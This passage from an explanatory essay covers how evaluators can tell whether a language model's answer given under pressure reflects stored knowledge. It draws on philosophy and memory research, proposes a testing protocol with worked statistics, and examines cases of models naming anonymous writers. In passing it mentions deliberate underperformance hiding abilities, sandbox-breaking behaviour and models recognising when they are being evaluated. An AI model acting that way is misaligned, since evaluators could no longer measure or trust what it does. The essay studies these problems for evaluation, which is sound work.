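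These replies preserve the principle that knowledge requires belief, but only by requiring very little for belief. For a language model, belief in this thin sense is almost the same as having encoded the fact. The philosophers then disagree mainly about words, because they all accept that Kate stored the date and felt unsure of it. The surveys can't help an evaluator find out whether a model has stored a fact, because readers are told in the story that Kate had learned the date. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel didn't test a version in which she had never studied the date and wrote "1603" anyway, which would have shown how much her studying affected people's judgements.

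### What people hold back

Psychologists have measured how much people know when they say "I don't know". In a free report, people may leave questions unanswered, while in a forced report they must answer every one. *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy* (Koriat and Goldsmith, 1996) separates two scores that are identical in a forced report but can differ in a free one. Quantity is the share of all the questions that a person gets right, and accuracy is the share of the given answers that are right. A witness who names three of the five people at a scene, and no one else, scores 60% for quantity and 100% for accuracy. If the witness also names someone who wasn't there, accuracy falls to 75% and quantity stays at 60%.

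In their earlier experiments, letting people skip questions raised accuracy by 19 percentage points and lowered quantity by only 3, a loss small enough to be due to chance. People therefore withheld mostly wrong answers. When a single wrong answer would cost them all their winnings, accuracy rose by another 15 points, but quantity fell by another 13. A quarter of the participants who faced this penalty made no mistakes.

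GPT-4o did much worse by this measure in the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues. When it could abstain, its accuracy rose by only about 5 points and its quantity fell by 34. The prompt had urged caution, but the people who stood to lose everything also had reason to be cautious, and they gained 34 points of accuracy in total and lost 16 of quantity. The comparison is only rough because the people and the model answered different questions.

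Koriat and Goldsmith attribute such differences to how well people monitor their own memory. Suppose one witness remembers little but can tell perfectly which details are right. Staying silent about the rest withholds no correct answers, and pressing this witness produces only errors. Another witness cannot tell which memories are right, so the answers held back are as likely to be right as the answers given, and this witness may have a correct answer even when saying "I don't know".

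People also differ in how well they monitor their own memory. *Memory, monitoring, and control in the attainment of memory accuracy* (Sahakyan and Kelley, 2003) found that older adults gave up more right answers than younger ones when free report let them withhold answers to improve their accuracy. Radford's Jean is an extreme case, since he would have withheld all five of his right answers. Few people are like him, but some models are, so if we interpret a model's "I don't know" as we would a person's, we may take it as stronger evidence of ignorance than it is.

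### Trying again

A person who gives more correct answers on a second attempt may have remembered more, or may just have become more willing to guess. Matthew Erdelyi and Joan Becker separated these explanations in a 1974 study using forced recall. Their participants had to produce a fixed number of answers on every attempt, guessing where necessary, so a greater willingness to guess couldn't explain any improvement. Over successive attempts, they recalled more of the pictures they had seen, but not more of the words.

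Lowering people's threshold for answering does little by itself to produce more right answers. Koriat and Goldsmith's review found that telling people to be less inhibited produces more answers, but most of the extra ones are wrong, and the number of right answers generally doesn't rise. A 1989 study by Erdelyi and colleagues did find an increase, but a large change in willingness to answer produced only a small gain.

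Models show nearly the reverse pattern. Blocking the word "unsure" roughly doubled LLaMA3-70B's accuracy on one set of questions. But in Tran's experiment, where the model had already committed to an answer, a short request to answer again made more right answers wrong than it corrected. Repetition without room to reason gave this model nothing like the improvement that people show with pictures. When a model goes from "I don't know" to a right answer, the simpler explanation is a lower threshold for answering, which an evaluator could test with Erdelyi's method by requiring an answer both times.

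### Giving way to an interviewer

Police interviews raise the same problem, because a suspect or witness who changes an answer under questioning may be remembering or complying. In 1984, the forensic psychologist Gísli Gudjonsson published a scale that measures two ways of giving in. An interviewer reads a short story aloud and asks 20 questions about it, 15 of them misleading. The "yield" score counts the misleading questions the person goes along with. The interviewer then tells the person firmly that they have made mistakes, asks for more accurate answers and repeats all the questions. The "shift" score counts the answers that change.

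Yield resembles a model's tendency to adopt an answer the user supplies, and shift resembles its response to an uninformative challenge. Gudjonsson's reason for scoring them separately also applies to models, because the two involve different pressures. Models also seem to process these pressures partly differently. Chen and colleagues found that responses to "Are you sure?" and to a stated opinion relied on mostly different attention heads.

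A shift score doesn't distinguish corrections from new mistakes. When Tran simply told a model that it was wrong, the model changed about six right answers to wrong ones for every wrong answer it corrected. If a witness changed answers this way, few investigators would treat one correct new answer as a recovered memory without knowing how often the witness had also given up a right answer.

### Right without seeing

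Blindsight is a real case resembling Jean's. Some people with damage to the primary visual cortex report seeing nothing in part of their visual field. In 1974, Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues described one such patient, D.B., who could point to lights and tell apart simple shapes in his blind area when they made him guess. He did far better than chance and was surprised to hear it, because he thought he had only been guessing.

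D.B.'s answers were reliable, and the objects in front of him caused them. But he had no confidence in his answers, and patients like him generally don't act on such information unless somebody tells them to guess. Augusto (2009) notes that psychologists speak freely of "unconscious knowledge", although the phrase is a contradiction in terms on the standard philosophical analysis.

The philosopher Ian Phillips argued in 2021 that these patients have faint, degraded conscious vision and a high threshold for reporting it. If he is right, D.B. is more like GPT-4o, which declined many questions it could answer, than like someone with a separate unconscious faculty. Either way, the evidence comes from long series of trials, because a single guess between two shapes has an even chance of being right by luck.

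### Four criteria and one pressed answer

These debates suggest four tests of knowledge: whether the answer is reliable across different wordings of the question, whether it comes from having learned the fact, whether the responder is confident, and whether they can use the fact. We can try these tests on the Gadsden exchange, in which the model gave the right name only when told to guess.

An evaluator could test for reliability by asking the question in many fresh chats and with different wordings. In the earlier worked example, the model names Gadsden 63% of the time when told to guess and 25% otherwise, so it passes a test that requires a majority of right answers only if the test tells it to guess. The reverse question that Calderon and colleagues would add, which purchase James Gadsden negotiated, doesn't help here because his name gives away the answer.

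Reliability also can't distinguish recall from inference, because a model that infers the negotiator's name from "Gadsden Purchase" will do so again whenever it thinks of the purchase's name. The evaluator could ask about deals that aren't named after their negotiators, such as the Louisiana Purchase, which Robert Livingston and James Monroe negotiated. If the model could name negotiators only when the deal was named after them, inference would be the better explanation.

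Radford's own criterion requires that the model answer "James Gadsden" because it learned from its training text that he negotiated the deal. Not every causal link to training is enough, as Armstrong's third man shows. A model might have picked up a false statement about the purchase, garbled it and so arrived at the right name.

Inference is a harder case. Ambardekar imagines a student, Saraswati, who has never read the date of Elizabeth's death. She has read that Elizabeth died in the year the "Father of New France" sailed to Canada, and that Samuel de Champlain sailed there a year before a treaty of 1604. She also remembers the word "Père", French for "father", on Champlain's statue. She suspends judgement but writes "1603", and Ambardekar argues that she knows the date because her evidence is just strong enough. By that standard, inferring Gadsden's role from the purchase's name could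 count as knowledge too. But that evidence is weaker than Saraswati's, since a purchase can also be named after a place or a politician who didn't negotiate it.

For a commercial model, the causal link is very hard to check, because outsiders can't search the training data or retrain the model without the relevant documents. Researchers can avoid this problem by teaching a model invented facts, as Davidson and colleagues did. Such experiments show how models learn to store and recall facts in general, but not where the commercial model got the name Gadsden.

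*Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (Gettier, 1963) cites A. J. Ayer's definition of knowledge, which requires a person to be sure of what they know. The model fails this test if we take its first reply at face value. Yet before it was told to guess, it gave "James Gadsden" a higher probability than all other names together, so it favoured the right answer without being sure of it. Anthony Woozley objected to such definitions in 1952 because examiners regularly credit nervous candidates with knowledge in oral exams. Most people also credited Kate with knowledge. Confidence therefore seems the least convincing of the four requirements, though it still matters to a user deciding whether to trust an answer.

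According to a lecture in the Gifford Archives, a person uses the fact that 7 × 7 = 49 when working out the size of a carpet, but knows it at other times too. The test is therefore whether the model could use the fact if it needed to. An evaluator could ask where the man who negotiated the purchase was born. To answer "Charleston", the model has to connect the purchase with Gadsden and Gadsden with his birthplace. If it fails, the evaluator should check separately that it knows where Gadsden was born. Each question needs a fresh chat, because the model can use a name already in the conversation even if it hadn't stored the fact.

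Sanyal holds that propositional knowledge requires the ability to retain, recall and use the proposition. People ordinarily judge more leniently. In another of Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel's stories, Ben has read that a bridge is closed but drives towards it while listening to music, and 67% of respondents said he knew it was closed.

The four tests give different verdicts depending on where the name came from:

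| Source of "James Gadsden" | Reliable in fresh chats? | Caused by learning this fact? | Confident? | Usable elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stored fact that the first question didn't bring out | Usually, if told to guess | Yes | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
| An inference from "Gadsden Purchase" | Usually | No, only from learning the purchase's name | Not necessarily | Often, by repeating the inference |
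| A lucky choice among many names | No | No | Probably not | No |
| A name the user supplied | No | No | Often | Only in the same chat |

Only the causal test separates the first two rows. Confidence can mislead, since a model may be unsure of a fact it has stored and sure of a name it has just copied. The causal link is the right criterion for deciding whether the model *recalled* the answer, even though it is the hardest to establish. A user who only wants a dependable answer can give reliability more weight than the answer's origin.

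### Where the comparison with people fails

Readers of Kate's story learn that she studied the date, which supplies the causal link, but they see her answer only once, so they can't tell how reliable she is. With a model, an evaluator rarely knows which documents produced the answer, but can usually measure reliability by asking the same question a thousand times in fresh chats. Evaluators can't test a person this way because the person remembers earlier attempts, which is why Erdelyi needed forced recall to interpret a second try.

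Kate's failure is also temporary. Rose and Schaffer expect her to recall the date once she calms down, perhaps later that day. A model's weights stay the same between chats, so waiting won't help it recall the name. That takes a different prompt, room to reason or another random draw. This makes it harder to say what would count as "masking" a model's knowledge, because no prompt is its normal condition in the way that calm is Kate's.

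A model has no real equivalent of Jean's remark about the Shakespeare course either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Memory* distinguishes remembering a fact, such as that Plato taught Aristotle, from remembering an event one has experienced. Jean vaguely remembers an occasion when he could have learned the date, which gives Tom some independent reason to think he did. Training doesn't give a model a comparable memory of reading a particular page. If it generates the explanation that it saw Gadsden's name in a biography, it does so in the same way that it generated the name, and the explanation may be just as much of a guess.

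Human memory differs less from a language model's generation of plausible text than the picture of memory as an archive suggests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Memory*, the prevailing view is that people normally construct their memories, and that this doesn't generally make them false. A model can therefore generate an answer afresh and still be drawing on something it learned.

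## How can an evaluator separate elicitation from capability?

Whether an answer given under pressure should count towards a model's score depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A dangerous-capability test measures the most a model can do, a reliability test measures what its users get, and a knowledge test measures which facts are stored in its weights. Suppose a model finds a serious flaw in a bank's software only after the user has insisted twice. A capability test should count this as a success, because a criminal would insist too. A reliability test should record that most users would have left without the answer. If the user had wanted a name instead, such as James Gadsden, an evaluator testing knowledge would also have to estimate how often two extra tries produce the right name by luck.

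The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a group of nine countries and the European Union, tells evaluators to settle their purpose first because it affects every later decision. For pressed answers, the three purposes call for quite different conditions:

| | Dangerous capability | Reliability | Stored knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
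| Tools | The best available | Those in the product | None that could look up the answer |
| Prompts | Tuned for the best result | Typical of real users | Any that don't give the answer away |
| Extra tries | Count if a criminal could tell which one worked | Count if users would make them | Count only above the guessing baseline |
| Worst mistake | Missing an ability | Overstating everyday performance | Taking luck or a hint for recall |

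### The case for strong elicitation

METR (2024), a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, argues in its elicitation guidelines that testing a model as it stands can understate the risk. A thief or an employee with access to the model could train it further. If a company releases it widely, some users will try prompts the evaluator never thought of. Active elicitation also makes it harder for deliberate underperformance to hide an ability.

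*The Elicitation Game* points out that researchers have often brought out abilities nobody had noticed in a model, sometimes long after its release. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which better elicitation improved performance as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have. Companies also define dangerous abilities by what a model can do under good conditions. For example, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) places GPT-6 Astra at the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity because of what it can do "with the right tools and access".

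The amount of computation matters as much as the prompt. The AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* varied how many tokens a model could use on each cybersecurity task. With 2.5 million tokens, the best models had an 80% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours. With 50 million, they had the same chance on tasks that take about 14 hours. If a model's score is still rising when the tokens run out, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

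More computation didn't always help. On a health benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. The institute's explanation is that extra computation helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code. This suggests that a large budget will help a model less with recalling a name than with fixing a faulty program, although some room to think does clearly help recall.

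METR's guidelines also help an evaluator interpret an "I don't know". METR distinguishes spurious failures, which have little to do with a model's underlying ability and which a small general fix removes, from real failures, which have no obvious fix. (It has another category for fixes that help on some tasks and cause trouble on others.) The failure is spurious if a model wrongly says it can't do something, and real if it lacks a fact that one particular task requires. A model that declines to name Gadsden could be failing in either way.

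The evaluator can't tell from the reply whether a failure is spurious or reflects a lack of capability, but can use METR's criteria to judge which remedies are fair. The fix for a spurious failure should work on almost any task and require no special knowledge of the subject. "If you are unsure, guess" qualifies, because the evaluator can add it to every question without knowing any of the answers. A hint such as "It begins with J" doesn't qualify, because the evaluator has to know the answer to write it.

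Some of METR's advice would harm a test of knowledge. METR wants models to have the best available tools, but a model with a web browser can look up Gadsden. METR also lets evaluators count a spurious failure as a success without rerunning the task, which would credit the model with a name that nobody has seen it produce. And it lets them rerun only the failed tasks, which on a multiple-choice test would give the model a second guess at the questions it got wrong.

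METR wrote the guidelines for long, practical tasks in which luck rarely produces a success, and for evaluators who would rather overestimate a danger than miss it. It still warns about lucky guesses, and its warning signs include some success on tasks that should be far too hard and scores that swing widely between runs of the same task, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10. METR calls its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses", and it had not yet run a full evaluation this way when it published them.

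### The case for default conditions

An evaluator who wants to know what users get should test the model roughly as people use it, because a right answer that appears only after a week of tuning the prompt doesn't help a customer who types one sentence. The International Network recommends keeping the prompts, style of interaction and level of difficulty close to real use.

Default conditions can include pressing the model. Saadat and Nemzer point out that people naturally ask chatbots questions like "Really? Are you sure about that?", while most well-known benchmarks stop at the first answer. A realistic test should therefore include ordinary follow-ups, even after right answers, because users can't limit their doubts to the wrong ones.

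A single laboratory may need both kinds of test. Anthropic describes several in the 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, its report on how it tested the model. To find out whether the model could run an online influence campaign by itself, the company tested a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual training to refuse harmful requests, and it fell well short of the required ability. The finished model refused, which was reassuring about the product, but a refusal couldn't have shown whether the model was able to run such a campaign.

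Anthropic compared how a model handled harmful requests in ordinary conversations on the claude.ai website and on the bare interface for developers. The website's standing instructions made the model handle these requests better, and Anthropic later found the same with Claude Mythos 5.1. A test on the bare interface would therefore have underestimated how well the model handles such requests on the website.

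Safeguards can also leave it unclear which model a score describes. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, took over partway through. The testers compared Fable with its competitors both on the tasks it completed alone and on those Opus contributed to. The combined result is more relevant to customers because it measures the service they pay for. The tasks Fable completed alone are better evidence of its own ability, but they leave out the science questions that set off the safeguards, so they may not be typical.

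The product can also hold a model back. When expert teams used Claude Mythos 5.2 in a test of biological risks, they reported serious operational problems. The system card, quoted at length in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, attributes these problems to the product and its tools, not necessarily to the model's capability.

Realistic testing has become harder as models have become better at recognising tests. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 and its more restricted twin, Fable 5.2, said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being evaluated. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. Sending a model the same challenge after every answer may well look like a test, so the cave rate in a strict experiment could differ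 from the one users see. The International Network adds that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

### A protocol for pressed answers

The elicitation guidance explains how to get a high score or a realistic one, but doesn't explain how to tell whether pressing brought out a stored fact. For that, an evaluator needs a controlled experiment. The model first answers a question that it is free to decline. The evaluator then saves the conversation and asks for a final answer under different conditions, or arms:

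| Arm | What the model receives before its final answer | What the arm is for |
|---|---|---|
| Re-ask | The first exchange and a request to answer again | Measures the effect of a second try |
| Challenge | The first exchange, "Are you sure?" and the same request | Shows, against the re-ask, what the doubt adds |
| Fresh chat | Only the question | Shows, against the re-ask, what the earlier exchange adds |

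Each of the following steps removes a particular error.

1. Fix the script and the number of tries in advance. An evaluator who stops when the right answer appears is giving it away. One who tries several challenges and reports the most successful is exaggerating the effect of pressing. The script should also fix how the messages are spaced. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Qwen 3.5 4B adopted false answers 27.3 percentage points more often when the pressure came over several turns than when it all came together at the end. Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*, propose that evaluators register their plan before they start, as medical researchers do for clinical trials. They may still change it, but they have to document and justify the change.

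2. Press right and wrong answers alike. Pressing only the wrong ones tells the model which answers are wrong and hides how many right answers the same message would have spoiled.

3. Keep the questioner blind to the answer key. A person who knows the answers may sound more doubtful after a wrong one. A program that sends identical text can't do this, but a second language model playing the user can, if its instructions contain the right answer. The people who mark unclear replies shouldn't know which arm a reply came from, or they may read an ambiguous answer more generously after a challenge.

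4. Include the re-ask and the fresh chat. Without them, the evaluator will credit the challenge with changes that any second attempt would have produced. Every arm needs the same final request. In their main study, Dutta and colleagues changed the wording of that request along with the history, and Llama 3.2 3B was right in 8% of cases in the same chat and 89% in a fresh one. When they kept the request the same, on a different set of conversations, it was right in 35% of cases with the full history and 91% with a neutral exchange in place of the argument. A fresh chat also removes several things at once, including the user's pressure and the model's own earlier answer, so a difference between the arms doesn't show which of them mattered.

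5. Force an answer in every arm. If only the challenge tells the model to guess, the challenge arm will collect lucky guesses and cautiously withheld answers that the other arms miss. The same sentence, such as "If you are unsure, give your best guess", should end all three.

6. Add questions about invented things. Nobody negotiated the "Hartwell Purchase", because there was no such purchase. A model that names a negotiator for it when pressed, and does so as readily as for real purchases, is showing that it will produce a name without having one stored. If it answers "Hartwell", it has also shown how it could have arrived at Gadsden. In a four-option version, the evaluator can mark one option as correct at random. The model should then score about 25% in every arm, and a clearly higher score means that the procedure is leaking the key.

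7. Allow full replies. Lee found that OLMo-2 never changed an answer when it had to reply at once, but gave up 19.7% of its right answers when it could write freely. The short format would have made it look immune to pressure. Even a generous limit can cut some replies off. With 1,024 tokens, Qwen3-4B gave up 38.7% of its right answers when the limit cut its reply short and 12.4% when it finished, although harder questions probably account for some of that gap. All arms need the same room, and so does the first answer, or else the evaluator may mistake the benefit of reasoning for the benefit of pressing.

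8. Retest recovered answers in new wordings. A lucky guess usually won't survive a new chat in which the evaluator has reworded the question and shuffled the options. The retest should include the same pressing, because the point is to learn whether the model can state the fact reliably under those conditions. A plain question might fail to bring out a fact that the model really has stored.

9. Report every stage. The report should give the right, wrong and declined first answers, then the changes in both directions for each arm. It should also count the wrong answers that the model replaced with other wrong ones, since the guessing baseline depends on them.

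Mistakes in the questions or the marking can still look like a change of mind. If the answer key is wrong, a model that abandons a true answer can seem to correct itself. Dutta and colleagues checked 690 of their questions by hand and kept only 457 after corrections. In Lee's early trials, the program that extracted answers from the model's text often picked an option the model had only mentioned while reasoning, so Lee relied on the letter probabilities instead. The International Network recommends checking any automatic marking against human judgements on a sample of replies.

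### An example with 1,000 questions

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 1,000 four-option questions. The model answers 600 correctly and 250 wrongly, and declines the other 150. When the evaluator tells it to guess on those 150, it gets 60 right. When the evaluator presses it once on each of its original answers, it changes 110 of the 250 wrong answers to right ones and 90 of the 600 right answers to wrong ones.

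| What the evaluator counts | Calculation | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| First answers only | 600 | 600 |
| First answers and forced guesses | 600 + 60 | 660 |
| The same, after pressing only the wrong answers | 660 + 110 | 770 |
| The same, after pressing right and wrong answers | 660 + 110 − 90 | 680 |

The same model, giving the same replies, could score 770 or 680, depending on which answers are challenged. Only someone with the answer key can get 770, because it requires leaving the 600 right answers unchallenged. A user who challenges every answer would get 680.

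The 770 includes 170 gains, 60 from guessing and 110 from pressing. Choosing at random among the four options would get an average of 37.5 of the 150 declined questions right. If the model always replaced a wrong answer with one of the other three options at random, about 83 of the 250 wrong answers would become right. Blind guessing would therefore account for about 121 gains, 49 fewer than the model made.

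That difference of 49 is slightly too low as an estimate of what the model knew, because a model doesn't need luck on the questions where it knows the answer. The correction for guessing allows for this:

Declined questions: (60/150 − 1/4) / (1 − 1/4) = 20%, or 30 questions

Wrong answers: (110/250 − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3) = 16%, or 40 questions

So luck explains about 100 of the 170 gains, which leaves about 70. The model may not have recalled all of those 70 answers, since it could have worked some out or ruled out an implausible option. If the model kept many of its wrong answers, blind switching would have corrected fewer than 83 answers, and knowledge would have to explain more than 40 of the corrections.

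Retesting would help identify which gains were luck. If the model guesses afresh in a new chat with the options shuffled, about 25 of the 100 lucky answers will be right again, and about 6 will be right in two retests. If the model reproduces all of the other 70 both times, the evaluator will be left with about 76 answers, nearly all of them reliable. A lucky guess based on a fixed preference, such as always choosing the most familiar name, would pass the retests more often.

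Pressing corrected 110 answers but made 90 right answers wrong, so the number of right answers rose only from 660 to 680. If each of those 200 changes had been equally likely to go either way, a gap of at least 20 between corrections and new errors would appear nearly one time in five, so the evaluator couldn't conclude from this result that pressing helps.

The re-ask arm could reduce the effect further. Suppose that repeating the question corrected 80 wrong answers and made 70 right answers wrong. The doubt in "Are you sure?" would then account for only 30 of the corrections and 20 of the new errors, and the rest would come from having a second try.

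The total an evaluator should report depends on the purpose. For reliability, the evaluator should start with 600 right, 250 wrong and 150 declined, and give 680 as the result for users who challenge everything. For dangerous capability, 770 could be a fair figure if a criminal could check each answer and keep pressing until one worked. For knowledge, correcting for guessing reduces the 660 right answers before any pressing to about 547 that reflect knowledge. Pressing adds about 40 more, for a total of nearly 590, far below 770.

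Open questions would remove much of this luck, because a model can't answer them by ruling out options. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen favour open questions in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI* for a fuller picture of what a model can do, though they acknowledge that multiple-choice answers are easier to mark automatically.

### Choosing among prompts

Evaluators rarely use the first prompt they write, and choosing the best of several can create a gain where none exists. Suppose an evaluator tests 20 prompts on 100 questions each, and the model's true accuracy is 60% with every one of them. Luck alone will make the scores differ, with a standard deviation of:

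√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 4.9 percentage points

The highest of 20 independent, normally distributed scores lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The expected score of the winning prompt is therefore:

60 + 1.87 × 4.9 ≈ 69%

The prompt would seem to add 9 points, but it would average 60% on new questions, like the other 19 prompts.

This calculation assumes that the errors are independent. In practice, evaluators usually test all the prompts on the same questions, and a model that gets a question wrong under one prompt will often get it wrong under the others. If the scores had a correlation of 0.75, the false gain would be half as large, between 4 and 5 points. Using more questions also reduces the false gain. With 1,000 questions and independent errors, the best prompt would score about 63%.

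Picking the best of many results tends to inflate the reported score. Lee tried probes on many layers of a model and at first reported the best layer, which raised the reported AUROC by about 0.02. Lee then chose the layer using separate data. Similarly, an evaluator who tries "Are you sure?", "Think again" and 18 other messages, then reports the highest correction rate, will probably overstate how well that message works.

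The remedy is to choose the prompt using one set of questions and report its score on another. The International Network considers not doing this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests using 2 to 5 questions for first experiments, 70% to 80% of the rest for tuning, and the remaining 20% to 30% for the final test, which evaluators shouldn't look at until they finish tuning.

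The network presents those shares as a rule of thumb, but the final test's share seems too small for a study of pressing. In the 1,000-question example, the final test would have 250 questions, and the model would answer only about 62 of them wrongly. A correction rate of 44% measured on 62 answers has a 95% margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Using half the questions for the final test would cut this to about 9 points. An evaluator comparing only three or four follow-up messages doesn't need 750 questions to choose between them.

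A much lower score on the final questions than on the tuning questions suggests that the prompt suits only the tuning questions. METR treats such a drop as a warning sign and recommends also trying a version with less tuning. Readers also need to know how many prompts were discarded, because they would interpret a score of 69% differently if they knew it was the best of 20. The AI Security Institute has its researchers report both negative and positive results, and the International Network wants evaluators to record every setting they tried and the reasons for their final choice.

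Testing a prompt on separate questions helps an evaluator avoid overstating what it can do, but the evaluator may still have missed a better prompt. Another message might bring out a fact that none of the 20 did. METR therefore asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and ideally to let another team try.

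## Did models that named anonymous writers recognise them or guess?

In April 2026, the journalist Kelsey Piper gave Claude Opus 4.7 a 125-word passage from an unpublished column and asked it to guess the author. It named her as the most likely author. In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, published in The Argument, Piper concludes that people who write a lot online will probably soon lose their anonymity.

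Nobody had suggested Piper's name, and there were thousands of possible authors, so random guessing is a poor explanation for the correct answer. But the model may not have recognised her prose. The passage had never been online, so the model couldn't have remembered it, but it could have inferred the author from the topic or dialect. It may also tend to name a few well-known writers whatever the text, and have been right because Piper is one of them.

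Piper first checked whether the software was passing her identity to the model. She had memory turned off and used an incognito chat. A friend got the same answer on his computer, and she got it again through the developer interface. Such leaks do happen. One reader who repeated her test kept getting Scott Alexander and Matthew Yglesias, then noticed that most of the model's guesses came from a list of writers in his settings. Once he deleted the list, the model repeatedly named Piper. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier models need only one text* that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, quoted a user's email address when attributing a text the user had written.

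Piper then tried other kinds of writing:

| Piper's text | Claude Opus 4.7 | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political column | Piper | Matthew Yglesias | Scott Alexander |
| School progress report | Piper | Freddie deBoer | Duncan Sabien |
| Film review | Piper | Piper | Ursula Vernon |
| Fantasy novel, about 500 words | Piper | K.J. Parker | Not reported |
| College application essay, 15 years old | Piper | Piper | Not reported |

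Piper had never published film reviews, so her usual subjects can't easily explain that result. The application essay is weaker evidence, because it describes competitive debating, which she had written about publicly, and Claude needed a longer prompt before it would name a student. ChatGPT and Gemini mostly named other established writers instead, and earlier models had done the same. In a post quoted in SFist's *writer discovers claude opus can identify her from 125 words* (2026), Piper says they generally gave "flattering wrong answers".

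### The missing control

All five texts in the table were Piper's, so a model that credited her with every essay or story would have got all five right. To rule this out, an evaluator needs the false-naming rate, which is how often the model names Piper when somebody else wrote the text.

Suppose an editor has 1,000 unsigned columns, 10 of them by Piper, and the model names her on 8 of those 10. The value of its answer depends on what it does with the other 990:

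| False-naming rate | Other people's columns credited to Piper | Share of "Piper" answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 396 | 8 of 404 (2%) |
| 2% | About 20 | 8 of 28 (29%) |
| 0.1% | About 1 | 8 of 9 (89%) |

A test using only Piper's columns would give 80% in every row. The other writers also need to have subjects and backgrounds similar to hers. If they were sports reporters, the false-naming rate could be close to zero even if the model credited her with every political essay.

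Piper tried some passages by friends who publish little under their own names, and Claude never identified the friends. Given one friend's messages from a private chat group, it named two other members, one of whom was Piper. She takes this as a sign that friends pick up each other's style. A habit of naming Piper would also produce this result, and she doesn't report how many passages she tried or how often her own name came up. At least one other blogger had a post confidently credited to Piper.

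A reader of The Argument suggested another reason for such a habit. Piper had been asking models to guess authors for some time, and if the training data included accounts of this, a request to guess an author could have been enough to lead a model to name her. The tests on her friend's computer and through the developers' interface don't rule this out, because they used the same request. Making that request with other people's texts would test this explanation.

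### Repetitions by other writers

Stevens tried the experiment with two new paragraphs about a jiu-jitsu move, a subject he believes he had hardly ever mentioned online. The model had denied knowing him, but in a separate chat, before it had any of his prose to identify him from, so the denial is weaker evidence of ignorance than it sounds. His prompt mentioned earlier identifications, which implied that he was a published writer. But Stevens reports that this introduction alone never produced his name, so the paragraphs must have contributed something.

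When other people tried his prompt, some got Stevens and others got Duncan Sabien or Sarah Constantin, who also write for the rationalists, an online community interested in reasoning and AI. One person got Stevens only after adding that the author was British, which suggests that the model was partly combining clues about the author's community and dialect. Stevens's own success rate fell from about 90% one day to about 15% the next. With the following version, Claude Opus 4.8, he got more refusals, and none of its guesses named him. The earlier successes are therefore a poor guide to what a user should expect, though they weren't necessarily luck, since the new version may have been less capable or less willing to identify him.

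Users call a model's ability to name anonymous writers "truesight". In *A case study on truesight capabilities of Claude Opus 4.7*, Järviniemi gave the model two short messages he had sent to friends, one of which mentioned testing Claude with a list of about 20 Finns. In 30 attempts, the model answered "Olli Järviniemi" 12 times, "Oliver Järviniemi" once and "Kaj Sotala" 17 times. Järviniemi describes the success rate as around 50%, though 12 of 30 is 40%. Sotala is a better-known Finnish rationalist, so the model may have inferred that the writer was a Finnish rationalist and then chosen among the few it knew.

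Another of his tests suggests that the model used his style. It named him in 6 of 12 attempts from a text on the philosophy of science, and in none of 12 after he removed one more sentence from the end. That sentence, about his worry that others would dismiss something as "non-Objective", added little about the topic. He stopped cutting the text when the model failed, so some of the sudden drop could be chance.

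Rauno Arike, an Estonian who posts on the same site, replied with evidence that the model was inferring names from details in the messages. The model named him in 7 of 10 attempts when the messages mentioned Estonia and a research programme called MATS. When he changed Estonia to Finland, it named him 5 times and Järviniemi 5 times. Given two sets of messages that didn't mention the programme, it named a different Estonian, Kaarel Hänni, in 15 of 20 attempts. If the model had been relying on Arike's style, changing one country shouldn't have led it to name Järviniemi half the time.

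Järviniemi also came close to measuring the habit directly when he gave the model a single bland sentence about a topic he had discussed with his mother and told it that it had to guess. When the model gave a name, the most common one seemed to be Scott Alexander.

Other reports are harder to interpret. Michael Lynch, posting as mtlynch, says the model named him from part of an unpublished book about writing for software developers. But he also blogs about that subject, and the model gave this as a reason. Another user got the same result with Lynch's text, then tried his own writing and got a list of prominent technology writers. According to FlowingData's *writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026), the columnist Megan McArdle found that Claude needed 1,132 words of her unpublished science fiction to identify her. If she kept adding text until her name appeared, the model had another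 chance to guess each time.

These are informal trials, usually with one writer and a few texts. People are also more likely to publish a surprising success than a failure, so the number of successes online is weak evidence of the success rate.

### Asking for recall first

A model could identify the writer of a new paragraph by its style without being able to quote anything that person had published, just as a reader may recognise a novelist's prose without remembering any passage word for word.

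In *Kinship, Not Recognition* (2026), a transcript from June 2026, a user named Clément first asked Claude Fable 5 whether it remembered a blog called "stateless", and then who had written it. The model gave only a vague description of the genre, then guessed several famous researchers who study the internal workings of models. When Clément objected that it was just listing famous people, it replied with different names, all wrong. It named Clément himself only after he revealed that the author knew a researcher called Daniel Tan.

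After the objection, the model gave a different answer that was no better, and it gave the right name after a clue about the author's acquaintances. This is good evidence that a correct name can come from inference even when the model's first replies sound like attempts to remember. It is weak evidence about whether the model can recognise a writer's style, because Clément hadn't given the model any of the blog to read. Later he showed it a fable that another copy of Fable 5 had written that morning, and it attributed the fable to a person. This is a single conversation, and the same model wrote the published commentary on it.

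### A controlled study

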